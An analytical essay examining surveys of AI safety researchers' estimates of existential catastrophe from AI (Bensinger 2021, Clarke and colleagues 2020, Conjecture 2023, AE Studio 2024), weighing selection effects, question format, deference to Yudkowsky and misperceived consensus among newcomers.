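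One commenter on that post called the claim misleading because of selection effects, comparing it to showing that most philosophers believe in God by surveying specialists in the philosophy of religion. The comparison is only partly fair, since Bensinger said that these were researchers on long-term AI topics and cited AI Impacts' survey separately for machine learning researchers. Still, 91% is not very surprising in a field that attracts people who already worry about AI.

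### Technical and strategy researchers

Respondents to Bensinger's survey could tick one box if they had done a lot of technical safety research and another if they had done a lot of governance research or strategy analysis. They could also tick both or neither. Of the 19 people he used to test his prediction, 15 were technical researchers, and 10 of them answered more than 10% on question 1. Only one of the other four did. Three strategy researchers, two at FHI and one who named no employer, gave similarly low answers, at or very close to 10% on both questions.

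With so few people, this is weak evidence that technical researchers are more worried. If the type of work made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur by chance about 18% of the time. MIRI also complicates the comparison because its respondents were probably all technical researchers. Without them, five or six of ten technical researchers gave estimates above 10%, compared with one of four strategy researchers.

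Technical researchers also rarely expressed near-certainty. Bensinger later counted 27 respondents, regardless of employer, who had identified themselves as technical researchers. Nine of them gave at least 66% on one or both questions, but only three gave more than 80%, and at least two of those three worked at MIRI. In April 2022, a participant in a LessWrong debate guessed that about 35% of people working full-time on alignment would put the chance of doom above 80%, whereas 11% of the technical respondents had done so in Bensinger's survey a year earlier.

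The debate followed Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" essay. Shah guessed that repeating the survey might produce slightly more pessimistic answers because a "recent wave of doomism" had influenced some respondents, but Bensinger never repeated it.

### What respondents knew about the author

Many respondents knew Bensinger's views. He pointed out that anyone who had followed the forum argument might have shifted their own estimate toward his prediction. He also thought that some people might have wanted to please a survey author who considered the risk high, and that his job at MIRI could have made a difference. He had seen at least some respondents' names, since he removed them from the published spreadsheet.

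If these pressures raised everyone's answers equally, they would make the whole field look too pessimistic but wouldn't explain why MIRI's estimates were so much higher than those of other organisations. But MIRI staff were answering a colleague, so they may have felt more pressure than other respondents.

Researchers can also feel pressure to give low numbers. Bensinger argued that someone who calls a danger unlikely but worth attention sounds like a sober scientist, while someone who calls it likely sounds like a crank. One person who took a similar 2020 survey recalled feeling odd about giving 65% to outcomes that he expected many reputable people to put at 10%, but he gave his real estimate anyway.

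Nobody knows how the people who ignored the survey would have answered. Bensinger noticed that respondents with high estimates left many more substantive comments than those with low ones, and he wasn't sure why. If people with high estimates were also more likely to respond, the 44 respondents would be more pessimistic on average than the full group of 117 who were sent the survey. In an extreme case, where all 73 non-respondents would have given 10% on question 2, the mean would fall from 40% to about 21%. A planned entry for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, called the numbers "ridiculously non-robust" and asked readers not to cite them as evidence that experts predict a 30% chance of doom.

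### Hiring, influence or shared arguments

The gap between MIRI and everyone else is large enough that small changes in wording or turnout probably wouldn't remove it. Its cause is much harder to determine, because respondents were asked for their employer and type of work but not their years in the field.

MIRI may have attracted and hired people who were already very worried. In that case, new employees would give about the same estimates as colleagues who had been there for ten years. Staff who became less worried might also have left, which would keep MIRI's average high even if colleagues had not influenced one another's views. Departures could also have lowered OpenAI's average, if its most worried employees were among those who had recently left. Bensinger contacted some of the people who had left but did not report their answers separately.

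Colleagues may instead have influenced one another, in which case estimates would rise with time at MIRI. Some participants in the 2022 debate believed this. One argued that near-certainty about doom came largely from Yudkowsky and some people at MIRI, and that many others who shared the view were deferring to them. The survey could not test this, partly because it did not separate independent impressions from all-things-considered views. One reader suggested asking for both next time and expected the all-things-considered views to be closer together.

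A third possibility is that MIRI's staff had studied certain arguments more closely than other people and found them convincing. Exposure to the arguments can't be the whole explanation, because many researchers at FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy also knew them well, and the median for question 2 outside MIRI was only 26%. But knowing an argument is different from spending years working on it, and the survey didn't record how well respondents knew the arguments or how long they had worked on them.

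A respondent's current employer is an unreliable guide to MIRI's influence. In the 2022 debate, one person described a recent lunch for 10 to 15 people who put the chance of doom above 75%. The guests included at least one person each from FHI, DeepMind and CHAI, but many of those at the lunch had dealt with MIRI or had once worked with or for it. Looking only at their employers may therefore exaggerate how far such pessimism had spread beyond MIRI. Bensinger's survey would have counted anyone who had moved from MIRI to DeepMind as a DeepMind researcher.

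## The Clarke, Carlier and Schuett survey: how researchers say their views changed

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked AI safety and governance researchers about changes in their views. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) summarises the answers from 75 of the 135 people they invited, a response rate of 56%, compared with 38% for Bensinger's later survey. Bensinger collected estimates at a single point in time, so his data cannot show whether anyone's views had changed.

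Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited people who worked independently or at one of a dozen or more organisations. These included MIRI, FHI, CHAI and Open Philanthropy, all of which Bensinger also surveyed, as well as the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. They wanted prominent researchers who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk, so most respondents were probably established. The published summary does not break the answers down by years of experience.

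### How likely, and by when

The summary leaves out the respondents' overall estimates of the risk. One of the organisers gave them in a reply to Bensinger's results.

| Existential catastrophe due to AI | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| At any time | 23% | 10% |
| Within the next 50 years | 12% | 5% |
| At any time, with no further safety or governance work from people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality | 32% | 25% |

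(Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.)

The survey's fifty-year period ends in 2070, the date Carlsmith and Soares used. Its median of 5% matches Carlsmith's first estimate, although his covered only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI systems. Soares's 77% is about fifteen times as high. The typical respondent put about as much risk after 2070 as before it, so a survey that stopped at 2070 would capture only about half of the risk they expected.

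The third row shows how much respondents thought their own community's future work would matter. The median estimate was 25% without that work and 10% with it. People who chose careers in the field have a reason to think the work helps, but the size of the difference also shows that many of them thought people could still change the outcome. Someone nearly certain of doom whatever anyone does would give about the same answer to both questions.

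The organisers defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that people could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A reader of the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* post on LessWrong pointed out that this technically includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AGI would have prevented if someone had built one in time. The organisers replied that they had meant to include cases like this but should have told respondents so. One of them guessed that most respondents had not thought of such cases.

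The blogger Scott Alexander, who had read the unpublished full paper, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* that individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%. He also concluded that even people working on alignment mostly put the chance of unaligned AI causing human extinction at about 10%. He misdescribed the question, which also covered misuse, war and futures in which humanity survives but falls permanently far short of its potential. Respondents' estimates for extinction by unaligned AI alone would have been lower.

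### Five ways it could happen

The organisers mainly wanted to know which kinds of catastrophe researchers found most likely. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability that it had happened in each of five ways, or in some other way.

- In the "Superintelligence" scenario, a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of taking over the world. The name comes from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.
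- In another scenario, developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems turn on humans once they are capable enough. Christiano described this in a 2019 essay.
- Christiano's essay also describes AI systems that pursue goals that are easy to measure, such as reported crime, instead of what people care about. Humanity gradually loses influence over its future.
- In the war scenario, humans fight a war that would not have become an existential catastrophe without developments in AI.
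- In the misuse scenario, someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe outside such a war.

The median estimates for the five scenarios were similar, between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was higher, at 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot, though. Each scenario got an estimate of 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three of them. Respondents' median confidence in their own answers was 2 on a scale from 0 ("completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly") to 6.

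A draft summary for the Alignment Newsletter cited this disagreement as one more reason not to take Bensinger's results too seriously. The disagreement also makes it hard to say what a newcomer would absorb from "the field", since in 2020 a newcomer who adopted one senior researcher's views could have ended up with a very different picture of the danger than one who adopted another's.

### What the 69% had lowered

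Clarke and colleagues report that 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in AI safety or governance, which is the survey's most relevant result for newcomers. If everyone answered the question, that is about 52 of the 75 respondents.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky first described how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and most people associate this scenario with them. By 2020, three-quarters of respondents gave it about 20% of the risk or less. Most also reported moving away from it, which counts against the idea that entering the field fixes a person's views near Yudkowsky's.

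It does not follow that they had become less worried. The organisers themselves caution that respondents may have come to think other scenarios more likely to happen first, without finding the "Superintelligence" scenario any less plausible in itself. Suppose that a researcher in her first year thinks that there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and that the "Superintelligence" scenario accounts for 60% of it:

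0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12

Some years later she thinks that the chance of catastrophe is 40%, but that this scenario accounts for only a quarter of it:

0.40 × 0.25 = 0.10

She now gives the scenario a smaller share of the risk and a lower absolute probability, even though her p(doom) has doubled. The 69% could include many people like her or none.

Many respondents may also have lowered the estimate because they heard about alternatives. The organisers note that almost all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Someone who joined the field in 2014 would have found one detailed story of AI catastrophe in print and might reasonably have given it most of the probability, then moved some of that probability to other scenarios as they came to take them seriously. This would explain the high starting estimate even if Yudkowsky's personal authority played no part.

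The change could therefore be due to the period as much as to the researchers' experience. In the discussion of *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel wrote that arguments for a slower take-off (the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable systems) had persuaded a number of people after they were published. Someone who read those arguments would have lowered their estimate whether they had spent two years in the field or ten. Comparing people who joined in different years would help separate the effect of experience from that of the date, but the summary does not include this comparison.

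The question also relied on memory, a weakness that the summary does not mention. Respondents had to recall an earlier estimate, sometimes from a decade or more before, which many of them had probably never written down. People often remember their old opinions as closer to their present ones than they were, which would hide some of the change. But researchers who are proud of having abandoned a simple view may exaggerate how firmly they once held it. The survey also could not reach anyone who had quit the field, whose views may have changed in a different way.

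It is also unclear how far the estimates fell. Drops from 70% to 10% and from 15% to 12% both count toward the 69%. The summary doesn't separate the other 31% into those who raised their estimate and those who kept it the same.

The lowered estimates are consistent with newcomers starting close to the founders' views and moving away from them as they learned more. They are equally consistent with newcomers never deferring to anyone and changing their minds as the literature grew. Either way, researchers' first-year views about how AI could go wrong were a poor guide to what they thought later.

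### Why Bensinger's median was three times as high

The two surveys took place nine months apart and approached many of the same organisations, yet the median answer to Bensinger's second question was three times the 2020 median.

| | Clarke and colleagues, August 2020 | Bensinger's question 2, May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 75 of 135 | 44 of about 117 |
| MIRI staff among those who named an employer | 1 of 43 | 5 of 27 |
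| Disasters covered | Any that people could have avoided by handling AI differently | Those from AI systems not doing what the people deploying them wanted |
| How people answered | Chose from 33 listed probabilities | Wrote in a probability |
| Mean | 23% | 40% |
| Median | 10% | 30% |

Logically the 2020 estimates should have been the higher ones, because that survey also counted wars and deliberate misuse. The gap grows if the comparison includes only AI systems with the wrong goals. The median respondent in 2020 put 50% of the risk on the three scenarios of that kind. Someone at the median on both questions would therefore have given them about 5%, a sixth of Bensinger's 30%. (This is a little too low, since "other scenarios" could include some misaligned AI too.)

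Bensinger's survey looks like the more unusual of the two. A reader who kept a database of published existential risk estimates noted that its results were roughly the fourth highest of about fifteen. This surprised him because most of the earlier estimates came from people at the same organisations.

The difference in MIRI's share could account for between 5 and 12 points of the 17-point gap between the means, depending on how many MIRI staff were among the people who named no employer.

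MIRI respondents account for much less of the gap between the medians. The median in Bensinger's survey was still 26% among people who named another employer, so the typical respondent in 2020 was less worried than the typical respondent outside MIRI in 2021.

Clarke and colleagues' 2020 survey left out OpenAI and DeepMind and covered a longer list of smaller groups. Bensinger thought it had therefore reached fewer AI researchers and more people at organisations whose main focus was not advanced AI. He also guessed that it included more people who had once carefully estimated AI risk but worked mainly on something else, such as biosecurity.

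OpenAI's inclusion can't explain why Bensinger's results were higher, since its staff gave a mean of only about 21%. The larger share of governance researchers in 2020 is a more likely explanation. In Bensinger's survey, three of the strategy researchers gave answers at or very close to 10%, the 2020 median. But three people is a small sample, and the 2020 organisers have not published overall estimates by employer or type of work.

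Clarke and colleagues asked respondents to pick from a list of probabilities from 0.0001% to 100%. Fourteen of the options were below 10%, only two were above 90%, and the middle option was 20%. Bensinger argued that having so many finely spaced options at the low end made low answers seem normal to respondents. He gave less weight to the order of the options, although he had to scroll down three pages on his screen to find 65%.

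Forecasting researchers have found that the format of a question can greatly change the answers. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed to the institute's survey of the public about human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 5% among people who answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million among people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

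Another commenter suspected that the examples had more effect than the odds format because they put very small numbers in people's minds. If so, the tiny probabilities at the top of the 2020 list could have had a similar effect. An employee of the institute, speaking for himself, expected a smaller effect on experts, most of whom already had carefully formed views. The first commenter answered that the effect could be thousands of times smaller and still matter. The two AI safety surveys differ by only a factor of three.

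A skewed scale would also produce the pattern in the data. It should have little influence on someone sure that the answer is 90%, but it could easily move someone hesitating between 10% and 25%. That would lower the median much more than it lowered the highest answers. Nobody has tested this by randomly assigning safety researchers from the same group to the two formats.

The organiser who posted the overall results thought that a future worth "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely than an "existential catastrophe", although the two phrases are meant to describe roughly the same thing. He added that some respondents in 2020 may have read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction" despite the definition, since people often skip definitions.

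In Bensinger's survey, the same respondents outside MIRI gave a median of 10% to his first question and 26% to his second. A gap of that size between two surveys could therefore come from asking different questions, even if the respondents agree.

**Deference.** A researcher who had taken the 2020 survey suggested that it went to a broader group, including himself and some former colleagues, and that people with less expertise defer more to what they see as the expert consensus. He thought experts might understate their fears in public, which would make the perceived consensus too low and lead people who deferred to it to give low answers. Garfinkel has the opposite worry, that deference to Yudkowsky makes newcomers too frightened.

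Both could be true of different people, depending on whom they treat as the experts. But the 2020 survey gives the suggestion little support. Its organisers tried to invite only people who had formed their own views. The man who made the suggestion had not yet seen the results, and he admitted that he was partly defending his earlier intuition. He believed that experts tone down their estimates in public, but the estimates in the 2020 survey, where he thought his answers were anonymous, were lower than those in Bensinger's.

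Of these explanations, MIRI's share has the best evidence, and it explains up to about two-thirds of the gap between the means. The rest of that gap, and most of the difference between the medians, probably comes from the answer scale and the mix of organisations, with wording having effects in both directions. The answer scale fits the shape of the data well, but the evidence for its effect comes from a study of the public. The organisers could test the effect of the mix of organisations by using their own records to compare estimates from people at the four organisations that both surveys approached.

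The median estimate among safety researchers in 2020 and 2021 could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. A fellow who arrived in 2021 with an estimate of 20% would have been at twice the median in one survey and noticeably below the median in the other.

### What the organisers would do differently

Clarke published the lessons from running the survey in October 2021. Nobody on the team had run a large survey before, and he advised anyone planning one to recruit someone who had. The team had tested the questions on about ten people, who thought aloud while filling in the questionnaire. The testers were good at finding problems but bad at suggesting fixes. One would suggest a change and the next would suggest changing it back, as happened with whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive.

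Clarke mainly regretted asking for so many precise probabilities about imprecise ideas. Respondents who understood a scenario differently were in effect answering different questions, and the organisers could not always tell when this had happened. Several respondents pointed out that the scenarios overlapped. Clarke would have included more open questions and seriously considered interviews, which are practical when the whole population is about a hundred people. Interviewers can check what a person means by "existential catastrophe" and can go back to earlier interviewees with an improved question. They could also have asked each of the 69% how far their estimate had fallen, and why.

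A survey specialist who replied to Clarke agreed that open questions have advantages but warned that they take much more effort to answer, which can make people tired or annoyed enough to skip questions or answer the rest carelessly. The people who give up are unlikely to be a random selection, so using open questions to learn more from each person may make the sample less representative.

The organisers also planned to study which arguments had led people to work on AI safety and governance. They divided the arguments into "general" and "specific", but some respondents rejected or did not understand the distinction, and the team could draw no clear conclusions. Clarke came to think that people's reasons for choosing their work are too individual to fit categories that suit everyone. Clearer answers might have helped to show whether researchers entered the field because of the founders' arguments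 or for other reasons.

The team did not preregister the analysis by publishing its hypotheses and methods before collecting data. Clarke wrote that they had mostly hoped to find something interesting in the results, and that reviewers found flaws in their first conclusions. He considered this a reason to be somewhat more sceptical of the published findings. These problems matter less for simple counts like the 69% than for general conclusions about the field, but the organisers still chose which counts to publish.

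Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had promised that only the three of them would see the raw answers, which they regretted when they wanted help with the analysis. Other researchers therefore can't check whether the people who lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario had a lower p(doom) than the rest.

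## Conjecture's 2023 staff survey

The 2020 and 2021 surveys each covered a few people from many organisations. In April 2023 Conjecture, a London AI alignment company, polled only its own staff, and it published the results a month later. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour had founded the venture-funded startup to do alignment research on a larger scale, and it had announced itself just a year before the poll (Conjecture, 2022).

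Two months after the poll, Leahy, the chief executive, discussed AutoGPT on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). AutoGPT is a program that runs a language model in a loop so that it can pursue a goal. Leahy said he expected the world to end through systems of that type, though not that exact one, and that this was "just a matter of time".

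### What the staff answered

*Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023) reports 23 responses from across the company's teams. Conjecture had at least 22 staff by 2023, so the survey probably reached most of them. Non-response makes the earlier surveys hard to interpret, but it is a smaller problem here.

Staff answered two questions about extinction. In the first, they estimated the probability of "human inability to control future advanced A.I. systems causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the second, they estimated the probability of AI systems causing the same outcome "in general", with a note that this included "stuff like people intentionally using AI systems in harmful ways". Sala describes the first question as covering misalignment and the second as covering both misalignment and misuse.

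| Question | Median | Mean | Most common range | Highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 70% | 59% | 60% to 80% | "A few people" above 80% |
| AI in general | 80% | 71% | Above 80% | Three people above 90% |

Most people gave more than 60% on both questions, and nobody gave less than 10% on either. Each question has 22 answers. One of the 23 respondents rejected the premise, and two others skipped one question each. These counts are consistent only if the two skipped different questions and the person who rejected the premise still gave numbers.

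At Conjecture, unlike among AI researchers in general, the mean was below the median, because some low answers pulled it down. On the first question, at least 11 people must have given 70% or more for the median to be 70%. For the overall mean to be 59%, the other 11 can have averaged no more than about 48%:

(22 × 0.59 − 11 × 0.70) / 11 = 0.48

The less worried half of the company was therefore a good deal less sure of disaster than the median suggests.

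The staff attributed most of the risk to loss of control. Including all other causes, such as misuse, raised their mean estimate only from 59% to 71%. In the 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues, the median respondent attributed about half of the risk to scenarios in which AI systems have the wrong goals. On this point, Conjecture's staff were closer to Yudkowsky's account of the danger than those respondents were.

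Sala lists several limits. The questions gave no time frame, which was the respondents' main complaint, and Sala suspects that most people had roughly this century in mind. The answers also take account of safety work by Conjecture and others, so estimates that ignored this work would probably be higher. Sala adds that one employee gave a higher probability for the second question than for the first, and attributes this to a misreading. But the second question includes the first, so its probability should be at least as high. The employee presumably gave the higher probability for the first question, and the write-up swapped the two.

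Sala gives no separate figures for technical and other staff. A breakdown could be informative, because one outside estimate is that about a third of the company worked on products in 2023. Some respondents may have had no background in alignment research, and any who did not still gave at least 10%.

### The same question put to AI researchers

Sala based the questions on earlier public surveys so that readers could compare the answers with those of people outside the company. The first question has the same wording as one in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. The AI researchers in that survey gave a median answer of 10%, compared with 70% at Conjecture, where nobody gave an estimate below 10%.

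The second question matches less well. AI Impacts asked about "future AI advances" and did not mention people using AI to do harm. Naming a specific danger can make people give it more weight, so wording could explain some of the gap between Conjecture's 80% and AI Impacts' 5%.

The 60-point gap on the first question must come from differences in who answered, how the two groups were asked, or what they believed.

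The way AI Impacts asked the question probably didn't lower its results by much. It put the extinction questions near the end of a questionnaire that also included a passage by Stuart Russell on instrumental convergence and the danger of slightly wrong goals. Each person received only some of the questions, but anyone who got that passage had just read an argument for worrying, which should have raised their answers if it had any effect.

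Conjecture's staff received both extinction questions, whereas AI Impacts' respondents received at most one. This may explain why AI Impacts got a higher median for loss of control (10%) than for all causes together (5%), which include it. AI Impacts suggests that this could be chance, because different people answered each question, or that people tend to find a specific story more convincing than a general one. Conjecture's staff could see that one question included the other, and as a group they gave the broader one the higher number. Having to leave room for misuse would, if anything, have lowered their estimates for loss of control.

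The different dates of the two surveys also don't explain much of the gap. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between them, which could have frightened people, but the median was still 10% when AI Impacts repeated the loss-of-control question in October 2023, six months after the Conjecture poll.

Beliefs about timing are a more plausible explanation. Conjecture also asked when AGI would arrive, using a definition from the forecasting site Metaculus. Eighteen people answered, with median dates from 2027 to 2035, and most chose 2030 or 2035. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2022 survey gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2059. The definitions differ, and Sala thinks the Metaculus forecast of 2031 probably pulled the staff's answers toward it. Still, people who expect AGI within 12 years will see less time to make it safe.

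### New to the company, perhaps not to the field

Conjecture is useful for studying newcomers because the typical employee had been at the company for well under two years at the time of the poll. Only four people worked there in late 2021, and most of the staff joined in 2022.

Time at the company, however, is a poor measure of time in AI safety. According to Conjecture, its founders and early staff came mostly from EleutherAI, an online group that builds open-source language models, while others had been independent researchers. Leahy had led EleutherAI, which the introduction to his Clearer Thinking interview describes as a gateway for people interested in machine learning to learn about alignment. Someone who joined EleutherAI in 2020 could have been exposed to safety arguments for nearly three years by April 2023. Conjecture also recruited heavily from the effective altruism movement,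 where AI risk is a common topic.

Sala does not report how long anyone had worked in safety. AI Impacts asked its respondents how long they had worked in their research area and how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Conjecture's poll would have been much more informative if it had included the same two questions. The 23 people polled were probably a mix of newcomers and people who had spent several years reading about and discussing the subject.

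Even so, the poll shows that some people outside MIRI were about as pessimistic as those at MIRI. The median on the loss-of-control question matched that of the five MIRI respondents in Bensinger's 2021 survey, although his question was worded differently. The median was also close to Soares's 77% estimate for catastrophe by 2070. Very few of the staff were near Yudkowsky's virtual certainty, since only three of the 22 gave more than 90% even on the broader question.

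### Nearer to Leahy or to the wider field?

Leahy's own estimate was above 90% by November 2024, and someone who discussed the poll when it came out recalled a figure of about 90%. The typical staff member's answer to the first question, 70%, was therefore about 20 points below his and 60 points above the median AI researcher's 10%. Staff were also closer to Leahy on a log-odds scale, where the distance from 70% to 90% is about 1.35 and the distance from 70% to 10% is about 3.04.

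The comparison is less clear for the less worried half of the staff, whose average of at most 48% is slightly nearer to 10% than to 90%. If everyone had adopted the chief executive's number, there would not have been so many middling answers.

It is unclear whether Leahy and the other two founders took part. If they were the three people who gave more than 90% on the second question, and each gave about 95%, leaving them out would lower the mean from 71% to about 67%, so the rest of the staff would still be very worried.

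### Why the staff might have agreed with him

One commenter thought the results would look much the same whether or not AI was really dangerous. Leahy had founded Conjecture to work on alignment in a world where AGI arrives soon, and organisations tend to attract people who share their leader's views, perhaps in a slightly milder form. The commenter advised against changing one's mind about AI risk based on such filtered evidence, and said that similar numbers from AI staff at Facebook would be much stronger evidence.

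There is some direct evidence for this explanation. Leahy said in an interview that the company advertised its first round of hiring with only one post on LessWrong. Conjecture stated in its launch announcement that it assumed short timelines, and it accepted posts on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, as job applications. People who applied this way had usually already seen the arguments for worrying about AI, and those who found the arguments silly had little reason to apply.

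The commenter's objection is a strong argument against using the poll to estimate how dangerous AI is. It matters less for a study of newcomers, which must also account for who chooses to join. If hiring explains the numbers, people already had high estimates when they started their first safety jobs.

Staff may have become more worried after they joined. Conjecture was small, its chief executive, Connor Leahy, constantly argued for his views, and many employees were early in their careers. Some of the influence could also have come indirectly from Yudkowsky. In an interview about Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" essay, Leahy praised him as a thinker and mostly agreed that people would not solve alignment in time, though he thought they could if they had a hundred years. Employees who trusted Leahy could have moved toward Yudkowsky's view without reading him, the kind of deference cascade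 that Garfinkel worried about.

There is no direct evidence that this happened. Employees joined at different points over about a year and a half, so Sala could have compared their answers by starting date. But the earliest employees were the founders and their friends from EleutherAI, who may have been the most worried to begin with, so even a clear pattern would have been hard to interpret.

A colleague ran Conjecture's poll and analysed the answers, and the company published the results on its website. Sala does not say what Conjecture promised its staff about anonymity. AI Impacts told its respondents that it would keep their answers anonymous in anything it published, and most of them had no working relationship with the people asking. In a company of about two dozen people, an employee might reasonably suspect that colleagues could work out who gave the lowest estimate, and it is awkward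 to admit that you work on a problem you privately think is unlikely to matter.

This pressure seems to have had limits, since one person was willing to reject the premise and the less worried half gave answers averaging below 50%. But it could still have moved people who were unsure from 40% to 60% without the results showing it. Nobody gave an answer below 10%, as one would expect if sceptics felt uncomfortable sharing their views, although a small company that hired mainly through LessWrong may have had no sceptics.

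Another commenter doubted that the staff knew enough about hardware, and asked whether they had considered the minimum energy that physics requires for a computation. This mainly challenges their forecasts of when AGI will arrive. It could mean that their fears are mistaken, but the poll would still accurately record those fears.

Hiring is the best supported of these explanations and was probably the largest factor, since the company drew its applicants from a community that already took AI risk seriously. The poll can't show how much of the 60-point gap hiring explains.

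### Polls at other organisations

Several people who discussed Conjecture's results hoped that other organisations would publish similar staff polls, but no other safety organisation or AI company appears to have done so since. Outsiders learn what people at the leading AI companies think mostly from employees who speak publicly, such as Hubinger at Anthropic, and from surveys that reach a few people at each company. Both sources depend on who volunteers an opinion, a problem that Conjecture's poll largely avoided.

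## Early-career researchers: the AE Studio survey and fellowship cohorts

AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers in early 2024. Unlike Conjecture, it asked them how long they had been in the field. About 60% had less than two years' experience, so most were newcomers in the sense used here.

### Who answered AE Studio's survey

AE Studio advertised the survey on 3 February 2024 in a LessWrong post, *Survey for alignment researchers!*, and promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each researcher who completed it. One reader asked whether people who had only taken an introductory course or joined a training programme counted as alignment researchers. The company encouraged anyone associated with alignment to take part.

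Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, write that they recruited nearly all their respondents through LessWrong. Most respondents were under 30. About 40% had two or more years in the field, and 18% (about 22 people) led or helped lead an alignment organisation. Those who named their organisation belonged to 24 different ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic and MATS, a research fellowship. Nobody named MIRI or Conjecture, whose staff gave very high catastrophe estimates in earlier surveys, though some respondents may have worked there without saying so.

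Some readers doubted that the sample represented the field. One, who had abandoned the survey, expected the respondents to be junior people without full-time jobs in alignment, and the "leaders" to run small, informal groups. AE Studio answered that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had done it for more than a year. These figures rule out a sample of complete outsiders, but they don't show how large the leaders' organisations were.

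The donations also influenced who took part. One respondent heard about the survey through AI Safety Camp, a programme for new safety researchers. The camp's funding was in doubt at the time, and he wanted the $40 to go to it, though he wasn't sure he had done enough to count as an alignment researcher. Only 7 of 124 respondents said they were involved with the camp, but 37 of the 93 who earned a donation chose it.

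A sample with many beginners is useful for studying newcomers, as long as readers don't treat it as representative of the whole field. It still leaves out newcomers who don't read LessWrong, and they may be the least exposed to Yudkowsky's writing.

### What the survey asked about risk

Berg and colleagues do not report a probability of catastrophe. They describe the questions about alignment as ratings on five-point scales, for example from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", except for a few open questions and one about the qualities that make someone effective.

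Respondents generally disagreed that current research was on track to solve alignment, and more than 60% supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. Both answers suggest worry, but neither shows how likely respondents think a catastrophe is. Someone who puts the chance at 10% may support a pause because they consider that far too high, and would give the same answer as someone who puts it at 90%.

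On the survey's personality questions, respondents scored higher than the general population on neuroticism, which includes sensitivity to negative emotion. Such scores stay fairly consistent through adulthood, so respondents probably had the trait before they heard of AI risk. If it draws people toward safety work, some newcomers would arrive with high estimates of catastrophe that they hadn't picked up from colleagues. The evidence is thin, because the figures for the general population came from a different study and the survey's respondents were mostly young men who read LessWrong.

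### How respondents misjudged their colleagues

Respondents rated each statement twice, first for their own view and then for what they thought the alignment community as a whole believed. This let Berg and colleagues compare the community's actual opinions with its members' guesses.

| Topic | What respondents thought | What they predicted the community would think |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within five years | Most did not actively expect it | The community expects it |
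| Significant progress on alignment before AGI | Optimistic, or at least not pessimistic | Much less hopeful |
| Whether advancing AI and doing alignment research are incompatible | Mostly not | Mostly yes |
| The most promising research directions | Testing AI systems and studying their inner workings | The same |

The error about AGI matters most for newcomers. Someone who knows little about the field may reasonably give weight to what experienced people think, but they have to find out what that is, and most respondents had the wrong idea. Suppose a new fellow puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% if AGI arrives within five years and at 15% if it arrives later. On her own reading of the evidence, there is a 20% chance that it arrives within five years:

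0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.20

She then gets the impression that nearly everyone in the field expects AGI within five years, and she raises that chance to 60%:

0.60 × 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.30

Her p(doom) has risen by half, although she has learned nothing about how hard alignment is and most of the people she defers to do not hold the view that changed her estimate. Her mistaken belief that her colleagues were pessimistic about progress could raise it further. All of this could happen without her reading or admiring Yudkowsky.

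Berg and colleagues call their result a false-consensus effect, but psychologists normally use that term for people who overestimate how many others share their view. These respondents thought that their colleagues disagreed with them when most did not, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. It can last a long time, because people who think they are in the minority may keep quiet, and newcomers then hear only the supposed majority view.

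The survey results don't show where the mistaken impression came from. People with alarming views may talk more, as Bensinger's more worried respondents did, and a newcomer who learns about the field from forum posts could easily mistake the most active writers for typical researchers. Some people who answered AE Studio's open questions complained that the community was small, insular and too influenced by a few thought leaders. It is unclear how many did, because the company had a language model condense the answers and then picked out the main points.

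The comparison is also limited because respondents were guessing the views of the whole alignment community, but AE Studio checked their guesses against the views of people who answered a LessWrong post. If established researchers expected AGI sooner than the mostly junior sample did, the guesses could have been accurate for the field even though they didn't match the sample.

In AE Studio's companion survey of about 250 effective altruists, respondents predicted that their community would rate work on AI risk as more promising than they themselves did. In the discussion of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, someone involved in much larger surveys of the movement replied that those had produced different results. Reducing global poverty came only slightly ahead of AI risk, animal welfare came well behind both, and highly engaged members favoured causes that affect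 the long-term future. The respondents may therefore have seemed wrong about the community as a whole while guessing accurately about its most involved members.

The same could be true of the alignment survey, though probably not of every item. Respondents predicted each other's opinions on research directions very accurately, so the sample's views on these were not too unusual to guess. AGI timelines are a harder case because opinions about them can differ a lot between an AI company and a training programme.

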